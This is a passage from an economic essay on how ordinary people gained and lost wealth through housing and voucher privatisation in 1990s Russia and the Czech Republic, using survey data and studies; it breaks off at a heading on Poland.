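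Tenants could also take their time, and some waited until the late 1990s or even the 2000s to claim ownership. They worried about paying for repairs that the city had always carried out, or feared that the communists would return to power, as seemed possible before the 1996 presidential election. People in overcrowded flats would also lose their entitlement to a better one from the city if they became owners. In 2003, more than ten years after the scheme began, about a third of households still rented from the state or a municipality. They lost little by waiting, since rents were low and the offer remained open, whereas vouchers had an expiry date.

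Mortgages were rare, so hardly anyone could lose a flat to a lender. Yemtsov's survey data show almost no Russian households with a mortgage in 2003, and total mortgage lending was only 0.4% of GDP in 2004. This also meant that an owner who needed money could not borrow against part of a flat's value and had to either sell the whole flat or keep it.

All these conditions applied to flats at once, so we cannot tell from the Russian record exactly how much each one mattered, but the loss of the savings helps to narrow it down. Savers understood their deposits well, had often held them for decades and did not need to sell them. They still lost them, because the value of a deposit depended on what the government did to the rouble, so knowing an asset well is clearly not enough to protect its owner. Vouchers were claims on real factories, which inflation could not wipe out in the same way, but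 other people ran the factories. The occupants of a flat controlled it themselves, and its usefulness to them did not depend on the value of money or on a manager's honesty.

### Flats lost through fraud and forced sales

Some people lost their homes. In the 1990s, criminals known as "black realtors" targeted elderly people and heavy drinkers who lived alone, tricked or threatened them into signing over their newly privatised flats, and sometimes murdered them. Other owners sold because they had debts or could not afford food, and moved somewhere smaller or in with relatives. Privatisation had made both kinds of loss possible by giving tenants ownership of flats that they could then sell or sign away.

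It is hard to establish how many people lost their flats this way. Yemtsov reports that fewer than 2% of Russians were moving home, presumably each year, which suggests that most new owners stayed put. However, a rate just below 2% would add up to nearly a fifth of the population over the eleven years to 2003, and the figure does not separate people who moved to a better flat from those who lost one. Household surveys also miss people living on the street or in institutions. Fraud and forced sales were probably uncommon compared with the number of flats transferred, but they hurt the people least able to recover.

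### Who received the valuable flats

Yemtsov used household surveys from Russia, Poland and Serbia to study who gained from housing privatisation. The Russian survey, which the state statistical agency carried out in 2003, covered about 45,000 households and asked owners what it would cost to rent a home like their own. Researchers used the answers to estimate a rent for every home, and Yemtsov converted the rents into property values. These values are rough because Russia had a very small private rental market. The average owner-occupied home was worth about €9,000 by this method, compared with about €13,000 based on estate agents' prices.

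In 2003, 61% of Russians lived in a home their household owned, about half of them in privatised flats. Home ownership is almost certainly higher now, because tenants continued to claim their flats after 2003. Surveys found that 78% of people in Poland lived in homes they owned in 2001, as did 91% of people in Serbia in 2003. Many Poles and Serbs had owned their homes under socialism, so fewer of them gained from privatisation.

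The table compares the poorest and richest fifths of the population in each country, ranked by how much they spent on things other than housing:

| | Poorest fifth living in privatised homes | Richest fifth living in privatised homes | Average value, poorest fifth | Average value, richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 19% | 41% | €13,900 | €14,300 |
| Poland | 8% | 32% | €21,300 | €23,500 |
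| Serbia | 10% | 25% | €43,200 | €46,600 |

Yemtsov concludes that better-off Russians captured the more valuable housing. According to the figures, this was mainly because they were more likely to have a privatised flat. Rich and poor Russians who got one received flats of nearly equal value. Privatised flats were worth about €13,500 on average, compared with roughly €4,300 for other owner-occupied homes. They made up 92% of the most valuable fifth of Russian owner-occupied homes and only 1% of the least valuable fifth.

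Many of the cheapest homes were houses in villages and small towns. The people living in them were already owners, so the state had nothing to give them, and they were also among those who lost most from the collapse of farms and factories. Officials and other favoured groups had received better flats under socialism, which they could now keep. A flat's value also depended on its location, so two families who received identical flats could end up with very different wealth. At the prices Yemtsov cites, a flat of 35 square metres was worth $70,000 in central Moscow and $5,600 in Magadan, in the far north-east. Average Moscow prices rose from $700 a square metre in 1999 to $1,000 in 2002, and reached about $3,000 by the time he wrote.

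The survey measured spending in 2003, not 1992, so these results need some care. Some households that received a flat may have been well off in 2003 because they lived in a booming city. Yemtsov does not claim to separate the effect of the flat from the effect of the city.

Gains from housing privatisation were still spread much more equally than spending. On average, counting people who received nothing, the richest fifth gained about 2.2 times as much housing as the poorest fifth, but spent five times as much. When Yemtsov includes the rental value of housing in consumption, Russia's Gini coefficient for consumption falls from 0.304 to 0.282. An earlier study he cites found a larger drop in 1993, from about 0.42 to 0.35, so housing seems to have lost some of its equalising effect as better-off people came to live in better homes.

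Poland's privatised flats were mostly of low or middling value, and only 8% of its most valuable owner-occupied homes came from privatisation. Polish cities also kept a good deal of housing to rent to people who could not afford to buy. The Gini coefficient for housing values among owners was 0.24 in Poland and 0.41 in Russia. Russia's figure rises to 0.63 if households that did not own a home are counted as having no housing wealth. This overstates its inequality, because most of these households were tenants who could still claim ownership of their flats for free.

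How many households own a home makes a large difference to how equal wealth is. Brzezinski and Salach (2020), in *Why wealth inequality differs between post-socialist countries?*, compared five countries in Central and Eastern Europe using surveys from 2013 and 2014. Differences in home-ownership rates accounted for up to 42% of the differences in the countries' wealth Ginis, and for at least 63% of the differences in the wealth gap between the median household and the one at the 25th percentile.

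### A home without an income

By 2003 privately owned housing in Russia was worth about €316 billion, of which €235 billion was in privatised flats. Household cash and bank deposits came to no more than about €94 billion. Flats had become the main form of wealth for ordinary Russians, and hardly any of that wealth produced money they could spend.

A flat saves its owner rent. Yemtsov estimates that housing made up 19% of the average Russian's consumption in 2003, counting the rent that owners would otherwise have paid. But many tenants had been paying almost nothing, so becoming owners saved them very little. Owners also had to pay property tax and eventually faced repairs. Privatisation laws often left it unclear who was responsible for roofs, stairwells and pipes, and many buildings decayed. They used two to three times as much heating as buildings in similar climates in Western Europe.

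The poorest fifth of Russians spent about €25 a month each on everything except housing. Those who owned a privatised flat had a property worth almost €14,000, enough to support a family of three at that level for 15 years. They were still poor because the flat gave them no money for food and they had nobody to borrow from. If wages disappeared, a family like this would keep its home but would need a pension, a state payment or some other asset to buy food. The flat's value might also grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, since Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to lag behind other assets under automation.

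Selling a flat was a realistic way to raise money only for some owners. A pensioner in central Moscow could have moved to a cheaper town and lived for years on the difference in price, but an owner in Magadan, where flats were already cheap, would have gained little by moving.

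## How Russia's vouchers left ordinary hands

Privatisation vouchers were much easier to sell than flats, because a family could exchange them for cash at a street kiosk. McLaughlin writes in *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* that many people invested theirs instead, but few Russians knew ten years later what had become of their shares.

### What a voucher could buy

The state savings bank began handing out vouchers on 1 October 1992. Every citizen, including newborns, could get one for 25 roubles. The state offered 148 million vouchers, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. By the end of January 1993, 95% of Russians had collected theirs, as Lieberman and Nellis (1995) report in *Russia*, a World Bank volume on the programme.

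Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, or about $25. Officials had valued the state property on offer at 1.4 trillion roubles, or 10,000 roubles for each of 140 million people. They based this on Soviet planning figures, which gave little indication of what the property would earn or sell for. The scheme's champions promised that a voucher would one day be worth as much as two Volga cars, according to Russia Beyond's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who had all advised the Russian government on the scheme, report in *Voucher privatization* (1994) that vouchers were trading at 60% below face value, or roughly $10, within two months.

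A holder could exchange a voucher for shares in their own workplace, bid with it at an auction of shares in another firm, sell it, or hand it to a voucher fund, a company that pooled many people's vouchers and invested them. Vouchers carried no name, so anyone who held one could use it. They were due to expire at the end of 1993, but the government extended the deadline to mid-1994.

People who worked in the firms had first claim on the shares. Staff meetings chose between three options, and by March 1994 about 74% of firms had picked the one that let managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares. The price was 1.7 times the firm's July 1992 book value, which was not adjusted for inflation of over 1,000% that year. Most other firms chose an option that gave staff 25% of the shares free, as non-voting stock, and let them buy another 10% at a discount. Firms were supposed to sell at least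 29% of their shares at voucher auctions, where teachers, nurses, pensioners and everybody else who did not work for a privatised firm had to compete for them. The state kept the rest for the time being.

An insider's voucher also bought more. Staff paid 1.7 times book value, so a 10,000-rouble voucher bought them shares with a book value of about 5,900 roubles. According to Lieberman and Nellis's figures, investors at the auctions held up to February 1994 exchanged 50.1 million vouchers for shares with a book value of 101.6 billion roubles, or about 2,000 roubles per voucher. A factory worker who used a voucher at work therefore got nearly three times as much book value as a schoolteacher who used one at an auction.

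### How many people sold and how many invested

In June 1994, weeks before the vouchers expired, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which 46% of Russians had invested their vouchers, 30% had sold them for cash, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. Russia Beyond gives a rosier account, in which half of holders invested at their own workplace, a quarter sold and a quarter of vouchers went to funds. It cites no source and leaves out people who never used their vouchers, so the poll is probably more reliable. Both put the share who sold at 25 to 30%.

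The vouchers are harder to trace, because a buyer could use one at an auction or sell it to a fund, so the same voucher can be counted as both sold and invested. Licensed funds had collected 45 million vouchers by May 1994, about 30% of the total, according to Lieberman and Nellis. Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* gives a later figure of 23.2%, or about 34 million, and counts about 500 active funds, compared with the 624 that held licences in May 1994. The difference of 11 million may be vouchers that belonged to funds that closed, or vouchers that funds sold to raise money.

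By mid-1994, about 40 million Russians owned shares in firms or funds, equal to 27% of the number of vouchers issued, though parents often held the shares for a whole family. Of these shareholders, 21 million held shares in funds, so at least 19 million held shares in firms directly. The privatised firms employed over 14 million people, which suggests that most direct shareholders owned shares in their own employer.

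### Selling for cash

People most often parted with their vouchers by selling them. These sales are well documented, but the reasons for them are less clear. The Moscow Times attributed them to a lack of faith in vouchers, while Boycko and colleagues had expected poorer people to sell because they needed money quickly. Inflation had just destroyed most families' savings, so many had nothing else to fall back on. Economists call this a liquidity constraint, meaning that someone with no cash and no way to borrow has to sell assets to meet present needs, even at a bad price. Both explanations are plausible, but the poll did not measure how poor the sellers were.

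A family of four that sold all its vouchers at the early street price would have received about $40. Lyuda, a Moscow pensioner interviewed by McLaughlin, bought and sold vouchers and shares from a folding table on the pavement. She made a little profit and paid the mafia for protection.

### Not knowing what a voucher was worth

Nobody could have calculated what a voucher was worth. The only figure available for most firms was the book value, and Boycko and colleagues thought a firm's market value could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 100 times that.

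The organisers designed the auctions to protect people who could not judge what shares were worth. Small investors handed in vouchers without naming a price, and the organisers divided the shares among all the vouchers received. If 1,000 shares were on offer, each voucher bought 25 shares when people handed in 40 vouchers, but only a quarter of a share when they handed in 4,000. Experienced investors could name a maximum price, but fewer than 2% of bidders did so in the first nine months. Most large investors also named no price, because the shares looked cheap at almost any price.

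The value of the shares a voucher bought depended on where and when its owner used it. The average book value per voucher ranged from 1,200 roubles in some months to 3,700 in February 1994. Most auctions were local, and by March 1994 some regions had sold shares in more than 370 firms while others had sold shares in fewer than 20. Russia Beyond reports that in the Perm region a voucher bought 6,000 shares in Gazprom, the state gas company, compared with 300 in the region around Moscow and 30 in Moscow itself.

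People lacked information, but there is only weak evidence that this made them sell their vouchers too cheaply. Professional investors also thought Russian shares were worth very little. In late 1995 the financier George Soros reportedly said that a controlling stake in the oil company Sibneft was "worth nothing". He expected the communists to win the next election and take it back, and someone who sold a voucher for $10 in 1992 was making much the same bet.

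### What the voucher funds did with them

Giving a voucher to a fund looked like the safest choice for people who knew nothing about companies, since the fund would spread the risk over many firms. But some funds were frauds. According to The Moscow Times, television carried a story almost every day about investors in an unlicensed fund whose directors had vanished with the proceeds. Nobody has a good count of the people who lost vouchers this way, partly because unlicensed funds reported to nobody.

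Licensed funds also disappointed their investors. Russia Beyond reports that only 136 of 646 funds, or 21%, paid a dividend, and that the rest were dissolved. It gives no source for this either, but few funds had much income to pay out. The firms they invested in rarely paid dividends, so some funds sold investors' vouchers to cover their running costs. The government banned funds from trading vouchers in May 1993, but some got round the ban by keeping vouchers they bought separate from those investors had given them. By May 1994, a few weeks before vouchers were due to expire, funds had invested only 27.6 million of their 45 million vouchers.

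Lieberman and Nellis explain that funds typically issued ten of their own shares for each voucher, whatever their investments were worth. If an early investor handed over a $10 voucher and the fund's investments doubled its value, the investor's ten shares would be worth $20. If a second investor then received ten shares for another $10 voucher, the fund would hold $30 for twenty shares, and the early investor's ten would be worth only $15.

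Even an honest and competent fund would have had little to share out. Funds collected 23.2% of the vouchers but got only 5.7% of the shares in privatised firms, according to Galbithink, mainly because they had to buy at auction while insiders bought at low fixed prices. The state also kept some shares. Auction prices up to June 1993 implied that all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion. On that valuation, the funds' 5.7% was worth $285 million, or about $14 for each of their 21 million investors. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different dates, but it suggests that cheap sales to insiders cost fund investors a great deal, even where nobody stole the money.

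### Unpaid wages and pressure from managers

Many workers who had bought shares in their own firm later sold them because their employer had fallen behind on wages. Such wage arrears spread through Russia in the mid-1990s. Guriev and Rachinsky write that workers were desperate for cash and sold very cheaply, to managers or to outsiders who were building up a majority stake. Vouchers expired in 1994, so arrears explain the loss of shares better than the loss of vouchers.

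Some directors may have withheld wages on purpose. Russia Beyond says the Soviet-era factory heads known as "red directors" did so to make workers sell, but it gives no evidence of how common this was, and many firms really had no money. Workers who had not been paid for months would have been in the same position whether or not the delay was deliberate.

There is better evidence that managers stopped workers from selling to anyone else. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 voucher funds, 69% of the industry by size. According to Galbithink's *Sellers of Shares to Voucher Funds*, 43.5% of them said that managers prevented workers from selling shares. Another 27.8% had trouble getting managers to record a purchase in the shareholder register, the list of the firm's owners. The funds had reason to complain, since they wanted to buy these shares,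 but managers' own behaviour is consistent with their account. In Galbithink's *Data on Share Sales to Russian Voucher Funds*, 94% of funds said managers were not active sellers, while more than half described workers as very or moderately active.

Workers who could sell their shares only to their managers could not expect a good price. Early surveys found that managers held about 13% of the shares in their firms. Guriev and Rachinsky report that by 2003, owners who had been industry insiders at the start of the transition controlled 42% of the Russian firms in a World Bank dataset.

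### Dilution

Workers who refused to sell could still lose most of what they owned through dilution, in which a firm issues new shares to favoured buyers and everybody else is left owning a smaller part of it. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a million shares and a welder owns 100 of them, worth $1,000. The directors issue four million new shares to a company they control, at one cent each. The firm gains $40,000, but the welder now owns 100 of five million shares, worth about $200.

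Vasilyev, who chaired a centre for protecting investors' rights, lists the methods used to take over Russian companies in the 1990s in *Corporate Governance in Russia*. Dilution comes first, and the others include bankruptcy, tampering with share registers and setting up a rival board of directors. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, argue that rapid mass privatisation will probably lead to massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling owners enrich themselves at the firm's expense, unless a country already has good ways to control it. They had earlier hoped that privatisation would quickly revive the economy.

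Large foreign investors were also at risk. The American Kenneth Dart owned about 12% of three subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. Yukos used various tricks to shrink his stake before settling with him in 1999, and accused him of blocking its plans to get a high price for his shares. Cases like this show that dilution happened in some of the biggest firms, but not how many of the 40 million small shareholders it affected, few of whom could have afforded a lawyer.

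### How those who kept their shares fared

If every citizen had received and kept an equal share of Russian business, each share would have been nearly worthless for years and then worth a good deal. The table divides three valuations by 148 million people. The first is the auction figure for all industry, and the other two are stock market totals from *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010).

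| Date | Total value | Value per citizen |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | $5 billion | $34 |
| October 1995 | $19 billion | $128 |
| 2005 | $549 billion | $3,700 |

The totals do not cover exactly the same firms, and much of the increase by 2005 came from higher oil and metal prices and from new owners reorganising the companies. Even so, they show how much the gains depended on waiting to sell.

Treisman's figures for the main Russian share index give a rough idea of what a family would have gained or lost by keeping its shares. If the shares were worth $100 in November 1995 and moved in line with the index, they would have been worth about $62 by September 1998, after the financial crash. By May 2008 they would have been worth about $3,470, an average return of 33% a year since 1995. Selling in 1998 would have seemed sensible, and many professional investors did. Share prices fell steeply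 again later in 2008.

Few small shareholders could have matched the index. Most owned shares in one firm, which might also be their employer. ZiL, the Moscow truck maker, had more than 100,000 employees, and the price at its auction implied a value of $16 million for the company. Shareholders were angry in 1994 when it paid no dividend. The new board fired the director and planned to cut up to 20,000 jobs, so a worker who had kept the shares could have lost their wage as well as going without a dividend. Andrei Maslov, a postal worker, told McLaughlin that he had put his whole family's vouchers into a Moscow construction firm and never heard from it again.

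Gazprom investors could do very well. About 30 years later, Russia Beyond calculated that 6,000 shares, the number one voucher bought in Perm, were worth over $30,000. At the same price, the shares one voucher bought in Moscow were worth about $150. Neither buyer would have known this in advance. These are examples of what was possible, and there are no comparable figures on how many original shareholders kept their shares that long.

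### The loans-for-shares auctions

Vouchers had given a lot of Russian industry to its managers, but the best-known fortunes are usually traced to a set of auctions in 1995 that did not involve vouchers. The government needed money and borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen, with state-owned shares in 12 large companies as security. If it did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could sell the shares and keep 30% of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders generally sold the shares to themselves.

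The bidding was hardly open. When Surgutneftegaz, an oil company, held its auction in Siberia, the local airport closed for the day, officials excluded one bidder over its paperwork, and the company's own pension fund won. Guriev and Rachinsky point out that the scheme also gave the bankers a stake in the 1996 presidential election, since they could expect to keep the shares only if Yeltsin won.

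Treisman compares what the winners paid with the stock market value of the shares in October 1995. The last column is the difference in dollars:

| Company | Winner | Discount | Amount underpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKoil | Existing managers | 89% | $342 million |
| Surgutneftegaz | Existing managers | 69% | $200 million |
| Yukos | Outside businessmen | 45% | $131 million |
| Norilsk Nickel | Outside businessmen | 13% | $33 million |
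| Sibneft | Outside businessmen | 16% | $21 million |

On these figures, the red directors received three-quarters of the $727 million discount, and the outside businessmen who became known as oligarchs received a quarter. Governments in other emerging markets have typically sold shares at about 34% below the market price, so Treisman considers most of the discounts unremarkable. Guriev and Rachinsky disagree and say the assets went for a small fraction of their value. Market prices in 1995 were an uncertain measure of value, because few shares traded and buyers feared a communist victory. The shares in all 12 companies made up 8 to 10% of the stock market's value at the time, and only about 7% in 2005.

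The $727 million comes to about $5 per Russian. By 2005, 7% of the market was worth about $38 billion, or $260 per person. The $260 figure is closer than the $5 one to what the public gave up by not keeping the shares, although the state might have managed the firms worse than the new owners did.

Guriev and Rachinsky identified the 22 business groups that dominated Russian industry in 2003. They found that only three, those led by Vladimir Potanin, Roman Abramovich and Mikhail Khodorkovsky, owed their fortunes to the loans-for-shares auctions. Two more used the auctions to strengthen their hold on companies they already ran. The rest had grown through voucher privatisation or by buying privatised firms from their managers.

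The auctions mattered more than the number of groups suggests. By the same study's estimates for spring 2004, those three groups were worth about $48 billion, or 43% of the 22 groups' combined $110 billion. Still, most of the groups, and more than half of the wealth, did not begin with loans for shares. Braguinsky's *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* cautions that the study covers only the largest groups and mostly describes a single point in time.

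### Yukos and the insecurity of large owners

Large shareholders' property was insecure too. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, he informally offered to leave the oligarchs' property alone if they paid their taxes and did not use their political influence against him. A poll taken a week after he met with them found that 57% of Russians had heard of this deal.

Khodorkovsky, who controlled Yukos, broke it by criticising corruption in the administration and supporting opposition parties and independent media. The authorities moved against him in 2003, and he and his partners were soon under arrest or in exile. The state took their shares. Khodorkovsky received an eight-year prison sentence, and his fortune fell from about $15 billion to $2 billion. By 2006 the state had taken over the main assets of four of the 22 groups, buying some at near the market price and others for much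 less.

Khodorkovsky got little public sympathy, partly because people thought the oligarchs had acquired their property unfairly. *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2006 survey in which 52% of Russians agreed that the state should nationalise most private assets. The paper also analyses interviews with 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries. Only 19% wanted to leave privatised firms with their owners and change nothing. Another 35% would have let the owners keep the firms if they paid what they were worth, and 29% wanted the state to take the firms back and keep them.

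People who had to cut back on food, accept wage cuts or sell belongings during the 1990s were more likely to want privatisation revised, mostly because they thought it had been unfair. Homeowners were much less likely to want this. These are correlations, but they suggest how small owners' losses made large owners' property less secure. Politicians can more easily take property from someone the public regards as a thief. Denisova and colleagues argue that in more corrupt countries, politicians tend to keep the property they take or give it to their supporters.

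### Where the wealth went

Vouchers did not replace the savings that inflation had destroyed. Even at the peak of the 2008 stock market boom, households' recorded financial assets were worth just over 70% of national income, no more than before the scheme began.

Meanwhile, a few people became extremely rich. Russian billionaires' combined wealth was between 25 and 40% of national income in most years from 2005 to 2015, according to Novokmet and colleagues, compared with 5 to 15% in the United States, Germany and France. Guriev and Rachinsky give lower figures of 19% for 2004 and 23% for 2006, measured against GDP, which differs slightly from national income. Billionaire wealth rose and fell with the stock market, but both sources put Russia well above richer countries. Forbes counted hardly any Russian billionaire wealth in the 1990s, so most of these fortunes became large only when share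 prices rose after 2000, by which time many small shareholders had already sold.

Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the wealth Russians held abroad was worth about 85% of national income by 2015, with a plausible range of 55 to 110%. This was roughly as much as the recorded financial assets of all Russian households combined. They infer the figure from decades of export earnings that never appeared in official foreign assets. Some of the money probably returned through offshore accounts as investment in Russian companies. Owners who feared Khodorkovsky's fate had good reason to keep money out of the country.

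### The reformers' defence

Anatoly Chubais, who ran the voucher programme, said in 2010 that until 1997 its main goal had been to stop communism. The reformers' strongest defence is that they had to move property into so many private hands so quickly that no later government could take it back, and that making citizens rich was at most a secondary aim.

Boycko and colleagues argue that they could not have sold the firms in the usual way. Few Russians had savings, and those who did were mainly former communist officials and black-market traders, so the public would have seen cash auctions as a gift to criminals, communists and foreigners. A fund that collected the proceeds for everyone would not have won support either, because people would "(correctly)" have expected bureaucrats to steal the money. Managers and workers received so much because they were strong enough to block privatisation.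 Delay would also have done harm, because managers were already stripping assets from state firms.

The vouchers worked as a political commitment to privatisation. When a less reform-minded government took office in January 1993, it could not stop privatisation without making almost the entire population's vouchers worthless. Yeltsin won the 1996 election, and Russia did not return to central planning.

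The reformers made vouchers tradable partly because they thought people would sell them even if the law forbade it, and that poor people would then get worse prices on a black market. They also wanted large investors to be able to buy blocks of shares, because an owner with a large stake would have a reason to supervise the managers. In 1994 they wrote that ownership would probably become more concentrated once workers began to sell.

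Some evidence suggests that concentrated ownership helped the firms. Treisman finds that the companies the oligarchs bought went on to do much better than similar firms that stayed with the state or passed to their old managers, and he credits those companies with helping growth after 1999. Most people would have benefited from that growth through jobs and wages rather than shares.

Yeltsin told the public that Russia needed "millions of private owners, not a handful of millionaires". According to Supyan, one of the original arguments for free distribution was that Russians had helped create the national wealth over decades and were entitled to a share. By that standard the scheme failed, because people received a share only once and most soon lost it.

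The scheme could have done more to help people keep what they received. It could have let people sell only a small part of their shares in the first few years, given the shareholder registers to someone other than the managers, and required shareholders' consent for new share issues. Each rule would have blocked one of the ways people lost shares. The reformers could reply that managers would have rejected some of these rules and that a weak state could not have enforced the others. They may well be right about Russia in 1992, where the courts and the government were in disarray. Russia's experience is weaker evidence about a country that has working courts and doesn't need to win managers over with concessions.

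The reformers achieved even their main goal only in part. They made it very hard to restore communism but did not make private ownership safe. Guriev and Rachinsky conclude that hurried privatisation, and the inequality that followed, increased public support for reversing it. By 2006 the state was taking back oil companies, a car maker and an engineering group.

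## The same kind of gift in the Czech Republic and Poland

Russians received their vouchers while inflation was destroying their savings, and many of them later went months without pay, so it is hard to tell whether those who sold chose badly or had little choice. The Czech Republic and Poland also handed state property to millions of adults in the 1990s, but in much calmer conditions. Most Czechs kept their shares, while more than half of Poles parted with theirs, and a survey recorded their reasons.

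### How the Czech scheme worked

Czechoslovakia launched its scheme in 1991, and the Czech Republic finished it alone after the country split in January 1993. Any resident citizen over 18 could buy a book of 1,000 investment points for 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages, according to Hanousek and Tuma in *Test of Permanent Income Hypothesis on Czech Voucher Privatization*. About 6 million Czechs, roughly three-quarters of those eligible, took part in each of two waves. They could bid for shares with their points or hand the points to a fund, but unlike Russians, they could not sell the points for cash. A firm's managers and workers got no special terms.

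Officials did not know what the firms were worth, so they set share prices through repeated rounds of bidding. *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994) describes the first wave, in 1992. Every firm's shares started at the same price, three for 100 points. Suppose a firm offered 1,000 shares. If people ordered 600, they got them, and officials cut the price of the other 400 for the next round. If orders came to 1,200 and funds had placed most of them, individuals got all the shares they had ordered and the funds got a little less. If orders came to 2,000, nobody got any shares, and officials returned everyone's points and raised the price.

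After five rounds, bidders had taken 93% of the shares. In the third round, 100 points bought 97 shares in one of the least popular firms, so a bidder who had waited could get about 32 times as many shares in it as an early bidder had.

The public was slow to take an interest. In November and December 1991, 7% of first-wave buyers bought their books, and 88% bought in January 1992, after private investment funds had begun to advertise. The financier Viktor Kožený ran the best known fund company, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with Harvard University and promised people ten times their money after a year. Investors placed 72% of all first-wave points with more than 400 funds. The 13 largest received 56% of those points, or about 40% of the bidding power that the state had distributed among millions of people.

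### What Czechs received and what they did with it

In January 1996, Hanousek and Tuma added questions about the vouchers to a regular opinion survey. The polling firm sampled 1,500 people and interviewed 1,263 of them. It asked whether they had taken part, whether they had chosen shares themselves or used a fund, and why. It then asked how much of the proceeds they had spent, invested elsewhere, moved into a pension fund, given to relatives or kept, and when.

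Only 460 participants, at most about half, knew how much their first-wave shares were worth. Their answers, in crowns, were:

| Monthly earnings | People | Mean windfall | Median windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 210 | 14,300 | 11,700 |
| 5,001 to 8,000 | 149 | 15,600 | 12,100 |
| 8,001 to 12,500 | 66 | 20,600 | 12,300 |
| Over 12,500 | 35 | 31,800 | 14,500 |
| All | 460 | 16,900 | 12,100 |

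Average earnings were about 8,000 crowns a month, so the median windfall was worth six weeks' pay, or about $460. Hanousek and Tuma suggest that people with higher incomes and more education may have picked their investments or timed their sales better. The gap between income groups is much smaller in the medians than in the means, though. One person in the top group reported 411,000 crowns, and without that answer the group's mean would be about 20,700, almost the same as in the group below. Education made a somewhat clearer difference, with a median of 11,500 crowns for people who had only basic schooling and 16,300 for university graduates.

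When asked whether they had spent any of the first-wave windfall on goods, 27% of respondents said yes, 48% said no and 25% gave no answer. About 43% said they were holding the shares as they would a savings deposit, 10% had moved money into another investment, and 3% had given shares to relatives. 13% had spent some of the second-wave windfall, which had reached people only about a year earlier.

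The Institute of Sociology at the Czech Academy of Sciences organised a separate survey in the same month, with 1,459 interviews. It asked people who had taken part in either wave how much of their shareholding they had sold:

| Shares sold by January 1996 | Participants |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7% |
| Less than half | 7.1% |
| About half | 16.3% |
| More than half | 4.7% |
| All | 19.3% |

Four in five participants therefore still owned some shares more than two years after trading began in earnest.

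### Were they saving for life?

Hanousek and Tuma wanted to test the permanent income hypothesis, which the economist Milton Friedman set out in 1957. It holds that people decide how much to spend by looking at the income they expect over their whole lives. Someone who receives a windfall should therefore spread it over all their remaining years. If r is the interest rate after inflation and T is the number of years they expect to live, the formula is:

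yearly spending = windfall × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)]

Hanousek and Tuma used an interest rate of 5%. At that rate, a person with 40 years left to live and a windfall of 12,100 crowns should spend about 705 crowns a year, or 23% of the total over the four years the survey covered. A person with ten years left should spend about 1,570 crowns a year, or 52% over four years. So the hypothesis predicts that people will spend a windfall slowly, but faster if they are old.

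Hanousek and Tuma compared these predictions with what men and women of different ages said they had spent. Older people had spent a larger part, as the hypothesis predicts, and for almost every group the predicted figure was within the survey's margin of error. Women over 66 and men aged 36 to 45 had spent less than predicted. People aged 26 to 35 had spent more, perhaps because they were starting businesses, or because they would otherwise have borrowed to set up a family home.

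This result depends heavily on how Hanousek and Tuma treated people who did not know what their shares were worth. The polling firm thought most of them had not sold, because sellers would know the price. In their preferred analysis, Hanousek and Tuma therefore gave these people an average windfall and assumed they had probably spent none of it. Suppose half the participants knew the value and had spent 40% of it. If the other half had spent nothing, the average would be 20%, close to the prediction for someone with 40 years left. If the other half had also spent 40%, the average would be 40%, far above the prediction. The assumption is reasonable, but the survey cannot confirm it.

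Respondents also had to remember up to four years of transactions. Some may have kept their shares but paid for a holiday out of their bank savings, which is much the same as spending the windfall, so the survey could understate spending. It could also overstate it, because many respondents probably counted a car as spending, while the researchers wanted to count it as an investment. Interviewers tended to miss very old and isolated people, and nobody knows how quickly these people sold their shares.

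The data do not distinguish people who never got round to selling their shares from those who kept them as part of a careful plan for old age. Many respondents said they did not follow the stock market, which suggests that inertia explains much of the decision to hold. Inertia is weaker support for the theory than planning would be, but it still kept the shares in people's hands. Most Czechs had savings before the scheme began, and unemployment stayed below 4%, so few had to sell their shares to buy food.

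### How fund managers took the value

At the time of the two surveys, Czechs who had kept their shares seemed to have chosen well. The main index of the Prague stock exchange had risen by 31% since September 1993, before allowing for inflation. But very few firms paid dividends, so households could get money from their shares only by selling them. The price they got depended on what managers left in the firms.

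Czechs called the removal of that value "tunnelling". Suppose a fund owns 20% of a factory on behalf of thousands of small investors. The fund's managers and the factory's directors set up their own trading company, and the factory sells it goods worth 100 million crowns for 70 million. The trading company gains 30 million. The fund's investors bear 6 million of the loss through their 20% stake, and the factory's other shareholders bear the rest. The small investors still own as many shares as before, and they may not notice the loss until the price falls.

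Nellis (2002), in *External Advisors & Privatization in Transition Economies*, explains why nobody stopped this. Nellis worked at the World Bank in the 1990s and admits to having been "among the infatuated" with the Czech scheme. Regulators had too little power over the funds, and the law was so weak that many of the transfers were formally legal. Banks owned several of the largest funds and had lent money to firms whose shares those funds held. If one of these funds had forced a failing firm to close, its parent bank would have had to write off a loan. The state still owned large stakes in the banks.

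In the early years, Kožený's funds paid investors what they had promised. In 2010 a Prague court convicted him, in his absence, of defrauding the funds' shareholders.

Share prices fell sharply as tunnelling spread. Foreign investors complained loudly, but most Czechs, Nellis writes, "could do little but grumble". Economic growth, which had passed 6% in 1995, fell to 0.3% in 1997 and turned negative in 1998. Governments then tightened the laws on investment funds and share trading and sold most of the large banks. These reforms protected people who bought shares later but did not return what the original voucher holders had lost.

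Czech households mostly kept their shares but lost money anyway because other people controlled the firms. In Russia, losing shares and losing money happened together. The January 1996 surveys recorded how many people still held shares, shortly before many of those shares lost much of their value.

### Poland's cheap certificates

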